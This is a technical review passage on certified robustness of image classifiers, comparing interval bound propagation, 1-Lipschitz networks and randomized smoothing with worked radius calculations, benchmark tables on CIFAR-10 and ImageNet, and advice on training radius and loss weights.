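These limits concern exact bounds. The theorem that allows a small error holds for IBP and every tighter relaxation, so using any of these methods does not rule out an accurate certifiable classifier. Tighter relaxations may still help by giving precise bounds for more networks. Baader and colleagues show that for convex functions of one input, the triangle relaxation is exact on an exponentially larger set of networks than CROWN-type bounds are. They suggest that training with tighter relaxations could find better networks if researchers can overcome the rough loss surfaces that have so far made such training perform worse than IBP training.

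The strongest ℓ∞ results at small radii also rely on complete verifiers, which can prove robustness wherever it holds, given enough time. For the networks in these results, IBP restricts accuracy mainly through the training loss, which can constrain a network more than a proof requires.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that 1-Lipschitz networks can draw complicated boundaries between classes, contrary to a common assumption about why they are less accurate. Every ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change to its input. Dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predicted labels, and therefore the same clean accuracy and true robustness.

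They also prove, under a mild technical condition, that for any two-class classifier there is a 1-Lipschitz function whose sign agrees with it everywhere. If a gap separates the two classes, some 1-Lipschitz network makes no errors. To show that these networks can fit arbitrary labels in practice, they train one on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it fits 99.96% of them.

The rescaling argument does not account for the size of the certificates. Dividing by L shrinks the gap between the top two scores, so a network with a large L keeps its accuracy but gets tiny certified radii. After rescaling, the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined could have a certified radius of at most 0.07 on their example image, about half the usual test radius of 36/255. The random-label experiment is also weak evidence about certified accuracy, since it measured only how well the network memorized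 its training images.

Better certificates are possible for the same boundary. The signed distance function gives each input its distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius equals the true distance to the nearest misclassified point. Béthune and colleagues apply it to the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier and show that no equally accurate classifier has better certificates. Nobody can compute that function for photographs because the best classifier is unknown, so a network has to approximate it from a finite set of images.

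Training may also aim at something other than accuracy. Béthune and colleagues prove that the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified points, can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap. Ordinary losses balance accuracy against certified radius, depending on settings such as the temperature. With settings chosen for accuracy, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but such settings reduce the certified radius.

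### Why corners need extra neurons

Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, found a limitation that remains even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly. Nearly all 1-Lipschitz networks are piecewise linear, including those that replace ReLU with an operation that sorts pairs of values. The edge of their certified region is a level set of the score gap, so it consists of flat pieces. The edge of the truly robust region lies at a fixed distance from the decision boundary, so it curves around corners, and flat pieces cannot match that curve exactly.

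Suppose a network separates two classes by the sign of max(x₁, x₂), so its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. This function is 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is the absolute value of its output. The point (0.8, 0.8) is 1.13 from the boundary, so it is robust at radius 1, but its certified radius is only 0.8.

In the unit square next to this corner, the network certifies nothing at radius 1, although about 21% of the square is truly robust. The share of the region that is robust but uncertified grows with the number of dimensions. Leino computes the truly non-robust share for a corner where d perpendicular flat boundaries meet. For d = 10 it is about 0.25%, so the other 99.75% of the corresponding cube is robust but uncertified, including points more than three times as far from the boundary as the radius requires. This is a thought experiment, and nobody knows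 how often images lie near such corners.

Adding neurons lets a network round its level sets. Leino tested this on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset whose points curve around a right-angled corner at exactly the required distance. Two hidden neurons are enough to represent a boundary that is robust for every point, but not enough to certify every point. He trained networks with 2, 20 and 200 hidden neurons. With 20, the certified accuracy was higher than that of the ideal two-neuron boundary but still clearly below 100%. With 200, it was nearly 100%.

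The factor of 100 shouldn't be carried over to image networks. Leino tried only three network sizes, each ten times the last, in two dimensions, and a deeper network might round a corner with less added size. The finding that certification needs a larger network is more credible, because it follows from the geometry. A piecewise-linear network needs more pieces to certify a curved margin than to represent the boundary itself.

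The smaller networks flattened the corner and learned a different boundary, rather than keeping the right boundary and leaving many robust points uncertified. On real data, a shortage of neurons could therefore appear as low clean accuracy with little gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. A small gap shows that the certificate is tight for the trained network, but the certificate may still have reduced the network's accuracy.

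Leino recommends smooth activation functions, which would let level sets curve without extra neurons. Randomized smoothing already rounds corners by averaging over noise, but it has limits in high dimensions.

### The dispute over a cost in principle

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't conflict in theory. Like Yang and colleagues, they assume that the classes are at least 2ε apart, so a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Leino proved that a Lipschitz function can implement this classifier so that its score gap certifies every robust point exactly.

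They also reject the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues because its classes overlap. In their view, asking for robustness there makes little sense, since an adversarial example is supposed to cause a mistake without changing the right answer. They accept that a tradeoff is unavoidable wherever the separation assumption fails.

The assumption that the classes don't overlap is the weakest part of the argument, because it rests on measured distances between images, which can't rule out overlap. But overlap can explain only a small part of the accuracy that certified networks lose on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

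The existence of an ideal function is also weak evidence that training can find it. Mangal and colleagues concede that this function may be hard or impractical to learn, and that approximating it with piecewise-linear networks takes more capacity than a merely robust boundary does. Leino adds that training rounds the level sets only near training images, so a network can label a new image correctly and robustly and still fail to certify it.

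The two sides disagree largely because they hold different things fixed. With unlimited neurons and full knowledge of the classes, no known theorem shows that a certified classifier must be less accurate than a robust one. But when the network size and training set are fixed, certification can reduce accuracy even on perfectly separated data, as Leino's networks with 2 and 20 neurons show.

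## Choosing between randomized smoothing and deterministic certification

Randomized smoothing puts no restriction on a network's weights or layers, so it avoids the limits of interval bounds and 1-Lipschitz networks. But the network has to classify very noisy images thousands of times for each certificate. Which approach loses less accuracy depends on the norm, the radius and the image size.

### From votes to a radius

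Suppose the network returns class A on a share p_A of all noisy copies of an image, and the runner-up, class B, on a share p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority label stays A for every change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The proof uses no information about the network except these two shares, so it must hold even for the network that would lose votes fastest. Changing the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Class A loses the most votes if its region ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In that direction, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. After the shift, A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. By the same reasoning,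 B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). These two worst-case shares are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

With σ = 0.5, and 90% of the vote for the top class against 10% for the runner-up B, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If B had only 5% and other classes shared the rest, the radius would be 0.73.

No method can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, but a particular network may be robust beyond its certified radius R. Cohen and colleagues tested this by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier. They changed the label within 1.5R for 17% of the certified images and within 2R for 53%, so for about half the images the true radius is at most twice the certified one.

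### The ceiling set by sampling

To estimate p_A, Cohen and colleagues' program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its share of the votes. It then assigns the rest to a single rival, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). If the lower bound is 50% or less, the program abstains.

Randomized smoothing certifies a finite radius even when the vote is unanimous. A class with true share p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so at a failure probability of 0.1% the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this bound is 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. The limit is 3.20σ for 10,000 votes and 4.35σ for a million, so each tenfold increase in computation adds only about 0.5σ to 0.6σ.

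Merging all the rival classes into one understates the certified radius when votes are spread over many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-class formula can certify an image even if the winner has less than half the votes. With σ = 1 and vote shares of 40% for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the radius is 0.51, whereas the simpler program abstains. The two-class formula is harder to use because the program has to bound several shares at once without exceeding the allowed failure probability.

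### What the noise costs

To certify an ℓ2 radius r, randomized smoothing needs the winning class to receive at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the predictions on noisy copies of the input. For a radius of 1, that share is 99.997% at σ = 0.25, 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 84.1% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the required share but also hides more of the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, compared with 1 for the change it protects against.

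The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results, in percent, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Each column after clean accuracy gives the certified accuracy at one ℓ2 radius.

| Dataset | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
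| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47 | 34 | 22 | 14 | – | – |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling. At σ = 0.25, for example, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95.

Choosing a classifier only by its certified accuracy at one radius can lead to a large loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, smoothing with either σ = 0.5 or σ = 1 certifies 22% of the images, but clean accuracy is 66% with σ = 0.5 and 47% with σ = 1. The smaller σ is therefore better if 1.0 is the only radius of interest. Papers often report the best σ for each radius, so a row of published results may combine several classifiers, none of which achieves the whole row.

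*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that a point's certified radius first grows with the noise level σ and then shrinks, because more noise reduces the region in which a class wins the vote and can eventually eliminate it.

Higher resolution makes noise easier to tolerate. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise's standard deviation, so a classifier for small images can handle images twice as wide and high at double the σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that its certified radius then doubles as well. The same averaging at least halves the ℓ2 norm of any perturbation, so a 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius also doubles.

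### Better base models

Ordinary networks fail on heavily noisy images because they never see them in training, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Hadi Salman and colleagues' *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoids this retraining by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. It certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below Cohen and colleagues' 49%.

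Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths. The procedure for each vote is as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image.
2. Find the step of the diffusion process with the same ratio of noise to image. If a is the weight of the image at that step, σ² = (1 − a)/a. The model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 1.0, which gives a = 0.5.
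3. Multiply the noisy image by √a and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary network.

The certificate needs no new proof because the denoiser and classifier together form one base classifier. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a public diffusion model (552 million parameters) with BEiT, a public classifier (305 million parameters), and took 10,000 votes per image.

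| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

BEiT on its own has 88.6% clean accuracy, a matched baseline that 1-Lipschitz networks lack. Smoothing lowers this accuracy by 5.8 percentage points at σ = 0.25, 11.5 at σ = 0.5 and 28.6 at σ = 1.

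Running the diffusion model only once works better than its usual process of many small steps, which adds fresh noise at each step and can invent details that belong to another class. Training on a wide range of noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier reached 60.1% accuracy with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with a standard diffusion model trained on many levels. The method is weakest at large radii. At radius 3 on ImageNet, its certified accuracy is 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison. They suspect that a single denoising step also invents content when the noise is very strong.

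Later work tries to reduce the mismatch between denoised images and the classifier's training images. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) describes retraining the classifier on denoised images, using its confidence to filter out those the denoiser invented. The reported certified accuracy is the highest among denoising methods at every ℓ2 radius tested on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch. The 2022 figures are therefore a conservative basis for comparing smoothing with other methods.

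*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses the noise level σ separately for each image. This is appealing because, in the tables, σ = 0.25 is best at small radii and useless at large ones. But Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes the same σ for the original and the altered image, so choosing σ for each image requires an additional guarantee.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, to reduce computing time. It reports a nearly tenfold speed-up and a rise in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 29.2% to 81.0% at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes to the input). Such a large jump calls for caution because the smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on the network's true vote share, and an approximation can overestimate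 it. Unless a proof also bounds the approximation error, the 81.0% isn't comparable with ordinary certified accuracy.

### ImageNet at radius 1

Researchers usually test smoothing on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Hu and colleagues tuned a LipNeXt network for that radius, so the two methods can be compared directly. The figures below cover all 1,000 classes.

| Method | Extra training images | Clean | Certified at 1.0 |
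|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (1-Lipschitz) | no | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | no | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019 | no | 57 | 37 |
| Best smoothing without extra images, 2022 | no | 57.0 | 44.6 |
| Diffusion denoising with BEiT, 2022 | yes | 77.1 | 54.3 |

Carlini and colleagues' classifier has 31.9 points higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt and 36.1 points higher clean accuracy. It was trained on more images, so the fairer comparison is between LipNeXt and the best smoothing method trained only on ImageNet, which Carlini's team credits to Horváth and colleagues. That method still certifies about twice as many images as LipNeXt and has 16 points higher clean accuracy.

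Hu and colleagues also report certified accuracies of up to 30.0% at this radius, but those come from scaling runs on a subset of 400 classes, so including them could distort the comparison. The smoothing results come from small samples. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points, and Cohen and colleagues used 500, which gives about 4. Neither margin is large enough to change the ranking.

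Image resolution is a more serious uncertainty. Carlini and colleagues used 224 × 224 images, while Hu and colleagues don't state their image size. If LipNeXt's inputs were only 64 × 64, a radius of 1 would correspond to a radius of 3.5 at 224 × 224, where smoothing certifies very little, and the ranking could reverse. The smaller size is unlikely because ImageNet models usually use 224 × 224, but it is worth checking before choosing between the methods.

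Smoothing also leads at small radii. Carlini and colleagues reach 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at the much easier radius of 36/255.

### CIFAR-10 at small radii

The two methods are closer on CIFAR-10. Papers on 1-Lipschitz networks report certified accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), while papers on smoothing use multiples of 0.25. Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so smoothing's figure at 0.5 is a lower bound for its figure at 0.424.

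| Classifier | Clean | 0.141 | 0.25 | 0.282 | 0.424 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 images only | 85.0 | 73.2 | – | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | – | 68.6 | 55.8 | – |
| Smoothed Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 images only | 85.9 | – | 76.7 | – | – | 63.8 |
| Smoothed ViT, pretrained on other images | 91.2 | – | 79.3 | – | – | 65.5 |

Both smoothed classifiers use σ = 0.25 and a diffusion model, and Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned both on denoised images. Smoothing is clearly ahead at radius 0.424. At radius 0.141, linear interpolation between the published points gives certified accuracies of about 81% for the smoothed Wide-ResNet and 84% for the ViT, so LipNeXt with generated images is roughly level with them. LipNeXt also has the highest clean accuracy of the four. A σ below 0.25 would probably have suited the smaller radius better,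 but Carlini and colleagues did not test one, so smoothing may still have a small lead there.

### ℓ∞ changes and the dimension barrier

A smoothing certificate in the ℓ2 norm also covers ℓ∞ changes, but the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees shrinks as the number of colour values d grows. An ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d.

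Smoothing's ℓ2 certificates are still useful for ℓ∞ robustness when the images and ε are small. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. The smoothed ViT has 91.2% clean accuracy and certifies 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least 65.5% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The best interval-trained networks certify about 65% at that ℓ∞ radius, with clean accuracies of roughly 79% to 82%. Smoothing without outside data certifies at least 63.8%, with 85.9% clean accuracy.

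Interpolating between the ViT's published points gives a certified accuracy of about 69% at a radius of 0.435, above Zhang and Sun's 67.49% limit. This is only an estimate, and the limit may not apply to a network pretrained on other images.

At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, smoothing must certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and it does worse than deterministic certification. In Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the highest certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is 39.8%. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, so at 1.74 every method in that comparison must be below the 40.39% that SortNet certifies at 8/255. Cohen and colleagues' best figure at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 is 14%.

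On 224 × 224 images, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.52 for an ℓ∞ change of 1/255, 3.04 for 2/255 and 6.09 for 4/255, the usual test radius for adversarially trained ImageNet networks. With σ = 1 and 100,000 votes, smoothing can't certify a radius above 3.81. Higher resolution doesn't help, because doubling the width and height doubles √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same even if σ and R also double.

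Switching to another kind of noise doesn't remove the barrier if the noise is independent for each colour value. An attacker can raise all d values by ε, which raises their average by ε. The average of the noise has a standard deviation of only σ/√d and is close to normal for large d, whatever the original distribution. A base classifier that checks whether the average exceeds a threshold could therefore have a vote share of p and still have its majority vote flip at ε = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. A certificate based only on vote shares has to allow for that classifier, so its radius can't exceed this ε, which is about 2/255 at σ = 1 and a share of 99.9% on a 224 × 224 image.

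### Abstentions, failures and passes per prediction

Brau and colleagues name smoothing's computing cost and its probabilistic guarantee as the two obstacles to its use. They are very different in size.

Lowering the failure probability of a randomized smoothing certificate takes relatively little extra computation. With 100,000 votes, lowering it from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the votes restores it. Hu and colleagues consider even 0.1% too high for security-critical uses and say that reducing it takes many more noisy images, but the increase is modest for images with nearly unanimous votes. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy depends little on this setting. At 0.1%, a system that certifies a million images could still issue up to about a thousand false certificates, so systems that certify more images should use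 a lower failure probability.

The main obstacle to randomized smoothing is computing time. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 votes. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about 64 days. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier processes 825 noisy images per second on a faster card, so a certificate with 100,000 votes takes about two minutes.

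Predicting a label without a certificate needs far fewer votes. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program returns the leading class only if a statistical test, here at 0.1%, shows that it is ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise abstains. These are its results on ImageNet at σ = 0.25:

| Votes | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

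With 100 votes, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. Most abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier would have mislabelled anyway, so clean accuracy was only 4 points lower than with 10,000 votes.

Attackers can make abstentions much more common, even within the certified radius. Take the earlier image with σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% and a radius of 0.64. A change of length 0.5 can reduce the majority's share to 61%. With 100 votes, the test needs about 67 for one class, so the program usually abstains. With 1,000 votes, it almost always returns the right label. The certificate guarantees only that the true majority label doesn't change. A system that has to answer under attack also needs enough votes to detect that majority. If the system can't handle abstentions, for example by referring them to a person, its effective robust accuracy is lower than the certified figure.

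One pass through a deterministic network can also take a lot of compute. The largest LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters as the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues smoothed. A smoothed prediction with 100 votes may therefore take less than 100 times as long as a deterministic one, but parameter counts predict running time poorly, so both networks should be timed on the same hardware.

### Why average certified radius can mislead

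Many papers rank smoothed classifiers by average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test images, with misclassified images counting as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily high ACR. For instance, a network that labels every CIFAR-10 image "truck" is right on 10% of the test set, and its vote is always unanimous. With 100,000 votes per image, its ACR is 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases.

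ACR also rises when a model improves on images that are already easy. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.25σ. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods increase ACR at the expense of hard images. They then reached the best ACR on CIFAR-10 by deliberately favoring easy images in training, which included discarding hard images and optimizing easy ones to an extreme degree.

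The ranking by ACR can even depend on the number of votes per image. Suppose classifier A labels 40% of the images correctly with unanimous votes and gets the rest wrong, while B labels 90% correctly with 90% of the votes on each. B's clean accuracy is more than twice A's. With 100,000 votes, A has the higher ACR (1.52σ against 1.14σ). With 100 votes, the largest certifiable radius falls to 1.50σ and B has the higher ACR (0.68σ against 0.60σ).

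Sun and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distribution of p_A over the test images. For choosing a model, clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the required radius, both measured at the same σ, are easier to interpret.

### Which method to use

For ℓ2 perturbations on ImageNet-sized images, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser is the better choice if the system can run at least 100 passes per prediction. If the aim is only to estimate certified accuracy, the certificates can be computed in advance on a test sample, which removes most of the computation from daily use. If every incoming image needs its own certificate within a fraction of a second, a 1-Lipschitz network is the realistic option, though accuracy drops by tens of percentage points.

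On images of CIFAR-10's size, a 1-Lipschitz network is the better choice at ℓ2 radii up to about 0.15, because it matches smoothing's accuracy in a single pass. At radii of about 0.3 or more, smoothing's accuracy advantage is large enough to justify its extra computation for many uses.

To certify ℓ∞ changes of size ε on inputs of dimension d, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of ε√d, which gives a quick test for choosing a method. If the radius is below about 0.5, as for 2/255 on CIFAR-10, smoothing is worth trying alongside interval-based training. If it is above about 1.5 on small images, a deterministic method is better. On large images, smoothing can still certify ℓ∞ changes of about 1/255, but it is not useful at 4/255. Carlini and colleagues report 77% clean accuracy and nearly 38% certified accuracy at about 1/255.

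## Choosing the training radius and the balance between accuracy and certification

The training radius and the weights in the loss are the main settings that control the tradeoff between clean accuracy and certified robustness. Published settings are a poor guide because researchers have usually picked them to beat an earlier result at a single radius.

### Reading certified accuracy against radius

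A curve of certified accuracy against radius shows, for each radius r, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and certifies to at least r. The curve starts at clean accuracy, where r is 0, and falls or stays flat as r increases. The drop between two radii is the share of images whose certified radius lies between them.

The last row of this table shows BRONet-L, the 1-Lipschitz network with 68 million parameters that Lai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The other rows, from the same paper, are for comparison. All figures are percentages, and the radii are in the ℓ2 norm.

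| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvNet, cross-entropy loss | 77.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
| LipConvNet, logit annealing loss | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet-L | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |

BRONet-L mislabels 18.4% of the images. It classifies another 11.0% correctly but with a certified radius below 36/255. The radius is between 36/255 and 72/255 for 13.4% of the images, and between 72/255 and 108/255 for 14.7%. Each increase of 36/255 in the required radius therefore excludes more images than the one before. Raising it from 72/255 to 108/255 excludes about a quarter of the images certified at 72/255.

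Certified accuracy can fall much faster than robustness does. Lai and colleagues also used AutoAttack on a smaller version, BRONet-M, which has a clean accuracy of 81.1%.

| BRONet-M | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 69.9 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Attack accuracy | 76.1 | 69.7 | 62.6 |
| Unresolved | 6.2 | 14.4 | 22.2 |

At 108/255, certified accuracy is 40.7 points below clean accuracy, but successful attacks account for only 18.5 of those points. The other 22.2 points come from images on which the attack failed but the certificate was too small. A steep drop in certified accuracy may therefore reflect loose certificates at large radii rather than a fragile network.

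One pass over the test set gives a 1-Lipschitz network's certified accuracy at every radius, since each score gap converts directly to a certified radius. A network trained with IBP usually needs a new verifier run for each radius, so papers tend to report its certified accuracy only at the training radius. The usual CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 and 8/255 come from different networks, so a line between them doesn't show how either network's certified accuracy changes with radius.

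### Why the curves of two networks cross

The robust accuracy curves of two classifiers can cross, as in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. A classifier that averages the weak features has 99.9% clean accuracy, but an attacker who can move every feature by ε shifts that average by ε, reducing robust accuracy to 95% at ε = 0.024 and 50% at ε = 0.054. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% robust accuracy at every radius below 1, so the curves cross at ε = 0.024.

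Something similar probably happens in image networks. Training for a large radius makes a network drop fragile features that it could use if trained for a small one, so its certified accuracy starts lower but falls more slowly as the radius grows. The two LipConvNets in the table have the same architecture and differ only in their loss. The one trained with logit annealing, which requires wider score gaps, has 0.6 points lower clean accuracy but 3.4 points higher certified accuracy at 108/255. The certified accuracy curves of AOL Large and BRONet-L cross at about 76/255, though these networks also differ in architecture and size.

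Certified accuracy curves can cross for ℓ∞ changes too. De Palma's CIFAR-10 network trained for 8/255 has 55.18% clean accuracy, so it can certify at most 55.18% of the images at 2/255, where his network trained for 2/255 certifies 64.43%. At 8/255, the network trained for that radius almost certainly certifies more images than the other. Comparing two networks at one radius can therefore lead to choosing the wrong one for a use that needs a different radius.

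### Training radius against test radius

Training at a radius somewhat larger than the one the system must withstand often gives higher certified accuracy at the target radius than training at the target itself. A likely reason is that networks have smaller margins on new images than on their training images, so a network that only just reaches the target radius in training will miss it on many new images.

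Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to choose a training radius between one and two times the test radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the selected training radius was 1.14 to 1.55 times the test radius for SABR networks and 1.08 to 1.17 times for MTL-IBP networks. At 8/255, the IBP network with the highest certified accuracy was trained at 1.47 times the test radius, or almost 12/255. It reached 35.35% certified and 50.98% clean accuracy, compared with 32.83% and 56.87% for an IBP network trained at 8/255. The two networks also differ in other settings, so the radius explains only part of the difference.

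Lai and colleagues trained BRONet partly with EMMA, which adjusts the scores of the wrong classes according to a target radius before computing the loss. They set that target to 108/255 on CIFAR-10 and 72/255 on ImageNet, although their headline results are for a radius of 36/255. The noise level plays a similar role in randomized smoothing.

A larger training radius lowers clean accuracy because, as the factor grows, the network approaches one trained for the larger radius.

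### The weight on the bounds

In IBP-based training, the strongest control is usually the share of the loss that comes from the bounds. Each method sets it differently.

**MTL-IBP** balances accuracy and certification through α, the weight on the IBP loss, and the best value depends heavily on the radius. In the networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, α is 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255 and 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. Even a weight of 0.001 can matter because the IBP loss can be hundreds of times larger than the attack loss. At that weight, if the attack loss is 0.8 and the IBP loss is 200, the IBP term contributes 0.2, a fifth of the total.

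SABR sets the balance through the size of the box around the attacked image, measured as a fraction of the allowed region. A fraction near 0 gives adversarial training and a fraction of 1 gives plain IBP. The selected networks used fractions of 0.012 to 0.029 at 2/255 and 0.3 to 0.5 at 8/255. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also shrinks the bounds by a constant factor before each ReLU, which weakens the IBP term further. Both SABR and MTL-IBP can get a similar effect by attacking over a larger radius than the one the bounds use. At 2/255, the search raised the attack radius to roughly 2 to 3 times its default.

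**IBP and CROWN-IBP** have no attack loss, but they can mix in the ordinary loss on clean images:

κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · IBP loss

During the ramp-up, the phase in which the training radius grows from 0 to its final value, κ falls from a starting value to a final one. Later researchers set κ to 0 throughout, which Kaulen and colleagues found to be a mistake. Their tables appear to list the final κ as a fraction of the starting one, since some of the listed final values are larger than the starting ones. On that reading, the CROWN-IBP networks at 2/255 ended training with these weights:

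| Final κ | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 79.49 | 54.13 |
| 0.89 | 77.69 | 57.11 |
| 0.63 | 76.33 | 60.94 |

Even the network with the most certificates was trained with more than half of the weight on the clean loss. These figures show that a heavy IBP weight does a lot of damage and that the default of κ = 0 is far from the best setting at this radius.

CROWN-IBP has one more weight, β, which mixes its tighter bounds with plain IBP bounds. The best schedule found in the search kept β near 1 to the end of training at radius 2/255, but lowered it almost to 0 at 8/255. So at the larger radius, CROWN-IBP works best when it ends training as nearly plain IBP.

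### Temperature and margin in Lipschitz losses

A 1-Lipschitz network has no IBP term to weight, so the loss has to set the balance. Béthune and colleagues studied the logistic loss for two classes,

−log σ(y · τ · f(x))

where f(x) is the network's score, y is the label (+1 or −1), σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, and τ is the temperature. In an ordinary network, τ hardly matters because training can scale up the weights to compensate. A 1-Lipschitz network can't do that, and the usual default of τ = 1 leaves its scores too small for the loss to work well.

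Consider a network that classifies one image correctly with a margin of 0.2 and misclassifies another with a margin of −0.2. With τ = 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is only 1.2 times as large for the misclassified image, so training mostly widens the average margin. With τ = 20, it is 55 times as large, so training concentrates on mistakes. As τ approaches 0, minimising the loss amounts to maximising the average certified radius, which can produce a very inaccurate classifier.

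Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz networks with 0.4 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and varied the settings of three losses. Besides cross-entropy, the version of the logistic loss for many classes, they tried the hinge loss, which penalizes any score that falls short of a margin m, and the HKR loss:

−y · f(x) + α · max(0, m − y · f(x))

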